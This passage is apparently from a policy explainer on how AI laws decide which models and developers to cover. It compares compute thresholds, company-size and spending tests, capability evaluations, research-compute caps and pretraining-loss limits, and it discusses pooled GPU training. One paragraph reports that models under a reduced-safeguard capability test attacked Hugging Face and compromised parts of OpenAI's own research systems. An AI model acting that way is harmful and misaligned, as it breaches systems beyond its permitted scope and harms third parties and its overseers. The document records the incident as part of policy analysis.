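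Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, on 7 December. Lost Coast Outpost reports that it would lower the number of deaths or serious injuries in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk from 50 to one, and would make companies disclose incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The bill would also cover more companies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, supports covering more companies.

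### Should the line be 10^25?

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. The same number appears in the company's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. This threshold would lower the American one to match the EU's and cover many of the models that now fall just short of 10^26.

Lowering the threshold would help only temporarily. Cutting it to a tenth would offset about two years of progress if the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, or a little over three years if it halves each year.

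The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the draft would burden companies far from the frontier. He wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thinks some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

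"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for now, but the worry has some basis. Renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $19 million to $25 million at October 2026 prices, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.35 each year, the same run will cost $8 million to $10 million in three years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about twice as many models will be above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

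The usual answer is to add a test of the company's size. California did this in July 2025 with an amendment to SB 53 that limited the bill's main duties to companies with over $100 million in revenue, to spare smaller start-ups. By September, after opposition from industry, the figure was $500 million, according to a later analysis for the California Assembly. If a 10^25 threshold came with the same test, a small company could cross it without taking on a large developer's duties.

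A spending test would also cover a rich laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. SB 27, another California bill from 7 December, applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and have trained at least one model above 10^25. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain the definition in *Analyzing SB 27*. Even this test could miss a serious frontier effort, since a company could do a 10^26 run for roughly $200 million and still spend well under $1 billion in the year.

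A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several indicators of company size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 AI employees. Using more indicators makes the law less likely to miss a large company by accident, but it also makes it harder to predict which companies are covered.

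So the argument with Sacks is mostly about how to define a large company. The compute threshold matters much less once a size test exempts small companies. But the exemption removes any check on a small company that builds a dangerous model, and distillation and cheaper training both make that more likely to happen.

The EU can also designate smaller models directly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this power with the cost and revenue tests in US bills. Designation can cover a model that every numerical test misses, but the regulator has to find the model first, and the developer cannot know in advance that the model will be covered.

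Safety advocates have also criticized Anthropic's draft, complaining that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company has promised to revise the draft. California also has not settled which companies to cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53.

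### What could replace or supplement compute

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | Very large runs, before they start | Strong models trained efficiently or distilled from larger ones | Low |
| Capability tests | Dangerous abilities, however the model got them | Abilities that testers overlook or fail to bring out | High for each model |
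| Developer's revenue or spending | Large companies and all their models | Small companies with strong models | Low |
| Total research compute | Experiments and automated research as well as final runs | Developers that achieve a lot with little compute | High and continuous |
| Pretraining loss | Gains from better data and methods as well as from compute | Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Low once everyone accepts a common test |

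**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what regulators care about. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate on whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off limits.

However, a model's capabilities can only be tested once there is a model, so the results come after most of the training is over. Heim and Koessler accept that measured capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute, but think a first filter has to work earlier. There are also thousands of models, and no government can test them all thoroughly. Somebody has to choose which ones to examine, and training compute is an obvious way to do that.

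A poor test result is also weak evidence of safety, because the model may do much better with more time to reason or a little further training. Serious testing can itself be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a capability test for which OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, confirms that the models also compromised parts of the company's own research systems.

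Developer-level tests would solve the problem that Anthropic's disclosure exposed. Under the current state laws, only a company's models above the compute threshold count as frontier models. If the law applied to everything a large developer builds, it would also cover the Claude model that took 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Accounts and payrolls are also easier to audit than training runs. The drawback is that the rules would treat a company's most powerful system and its smallest transcription tool alike, unless the law also specified which models matter.

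**Total research compute** includes the experiments that a model's official total leaves out. SB 27 would cap the share of a very large developer's compute that could go to frontier research, which includes training, experiments and AI agents doing research. After changing a model's parameters, the developer would also have to wait before using the model to automate that research. The limits would start on 1 April 2027.

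The bill would require developers to publish monthly reports, with independent verification, on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, doing research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. This would take much more work than adding up the FLOP in one training run. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon, and an AI agent writing research code uses the chips in much the same way as one writing code for a customer. An auditor would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

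About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, so a 40% cap on that share would have forced a change, while a 60% cap would not have. But a company that tripled its chips could triple its research compute and stay within the same percentage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the bill also allows for absolute limits, which would close this gap. Mowshowitz endorses the bill as a way to slow AI development but expects some very good objections to its main provisions.

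Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested basing shared safety limits on pretraining loss. Unlike compute, loss measures part of the result of training. If a company finds a method that needs half the compute, the model's loss does not rise, so a limit on loss would still apply. Developers can also predict loss fairly well before a large run.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has three objections:

- Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows.
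- Developers could easily game the measure, so that the reported number no longer reflected the model's real ability.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which adds ability without lowering the loss much.

The third objection is the most serious for a regulator because it holds even if everyone reports honestly. A company at the limit would still want a better model, and the rules would allow it to get one through training that barely changes loss. The more the limit influenced developers, the less informative it would become. A compute threshold has less of this problem if it counts reinforcement learning, as the EU and state laws do.

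A common limit would also need a common test, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet have. An independent body could keep a secret set of test texts, but it would have to decide how to compare models that divide text into tokens differently.

None of these measures is clearly better than compute for everything a regulator needs to do, but several work better in combination. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, or with the number of users to find the most widely used. SB 27 pairs compute with spending. A low compute threshold with a size test would be a reasonable first filter, and regulators could then use capability tests to decide how strict the rules for each model should be.

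### Does pooling make large runs harder to see?

Current laws mostly rely on developers to count their own FLOP, and pooling does not change the total.

Pooling GPUs could make a training run's total compute harder for others to verify. A cloud company that hosts a whole run can confirm the total, but if ten hosts share the run, each can confirm only its own part, and somebody has to combine the figures. Several small sites are also harder to notice than a gigawatt campus. And when organisations with separate owners train a model together, lawmakers have to specify which of them is responsible for reporting it.

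Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware and policy, reply that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for this to matter. A government can keep track of a dozen companies, wherever they put their data centres. Five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which supports their argument. Training over the internet has so far happened in the open, because the organisers need to recruit participants. The largest known run of this kind used about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. A pool of rival companies would also involve contracts, network links and many people who knew about it.

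How reassuring this is depends on the threshold. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in nine months takes about 11,000 H100s, but reaching the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in the same time takes only about 110. Far more than a dozen organisations have that many. A treaty with such a low limit would need to keep track of small groups of chips, and pooling would make that harder.

Better methods will also let more companies match today's best models, since doing so will take fewer chips each year. Watching only the largest chip owners would eventually no longer be enough to find every model that good, although those owners would probably still build the newest frontier models.

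Ordinary secrecy is a bigger obstacle to current laws than pooling GPUs, as Anthropic's late disclosure about its Claude models shows. SB 27's monthly reports would help with both because they would cover a company's computing power wherever it is located.
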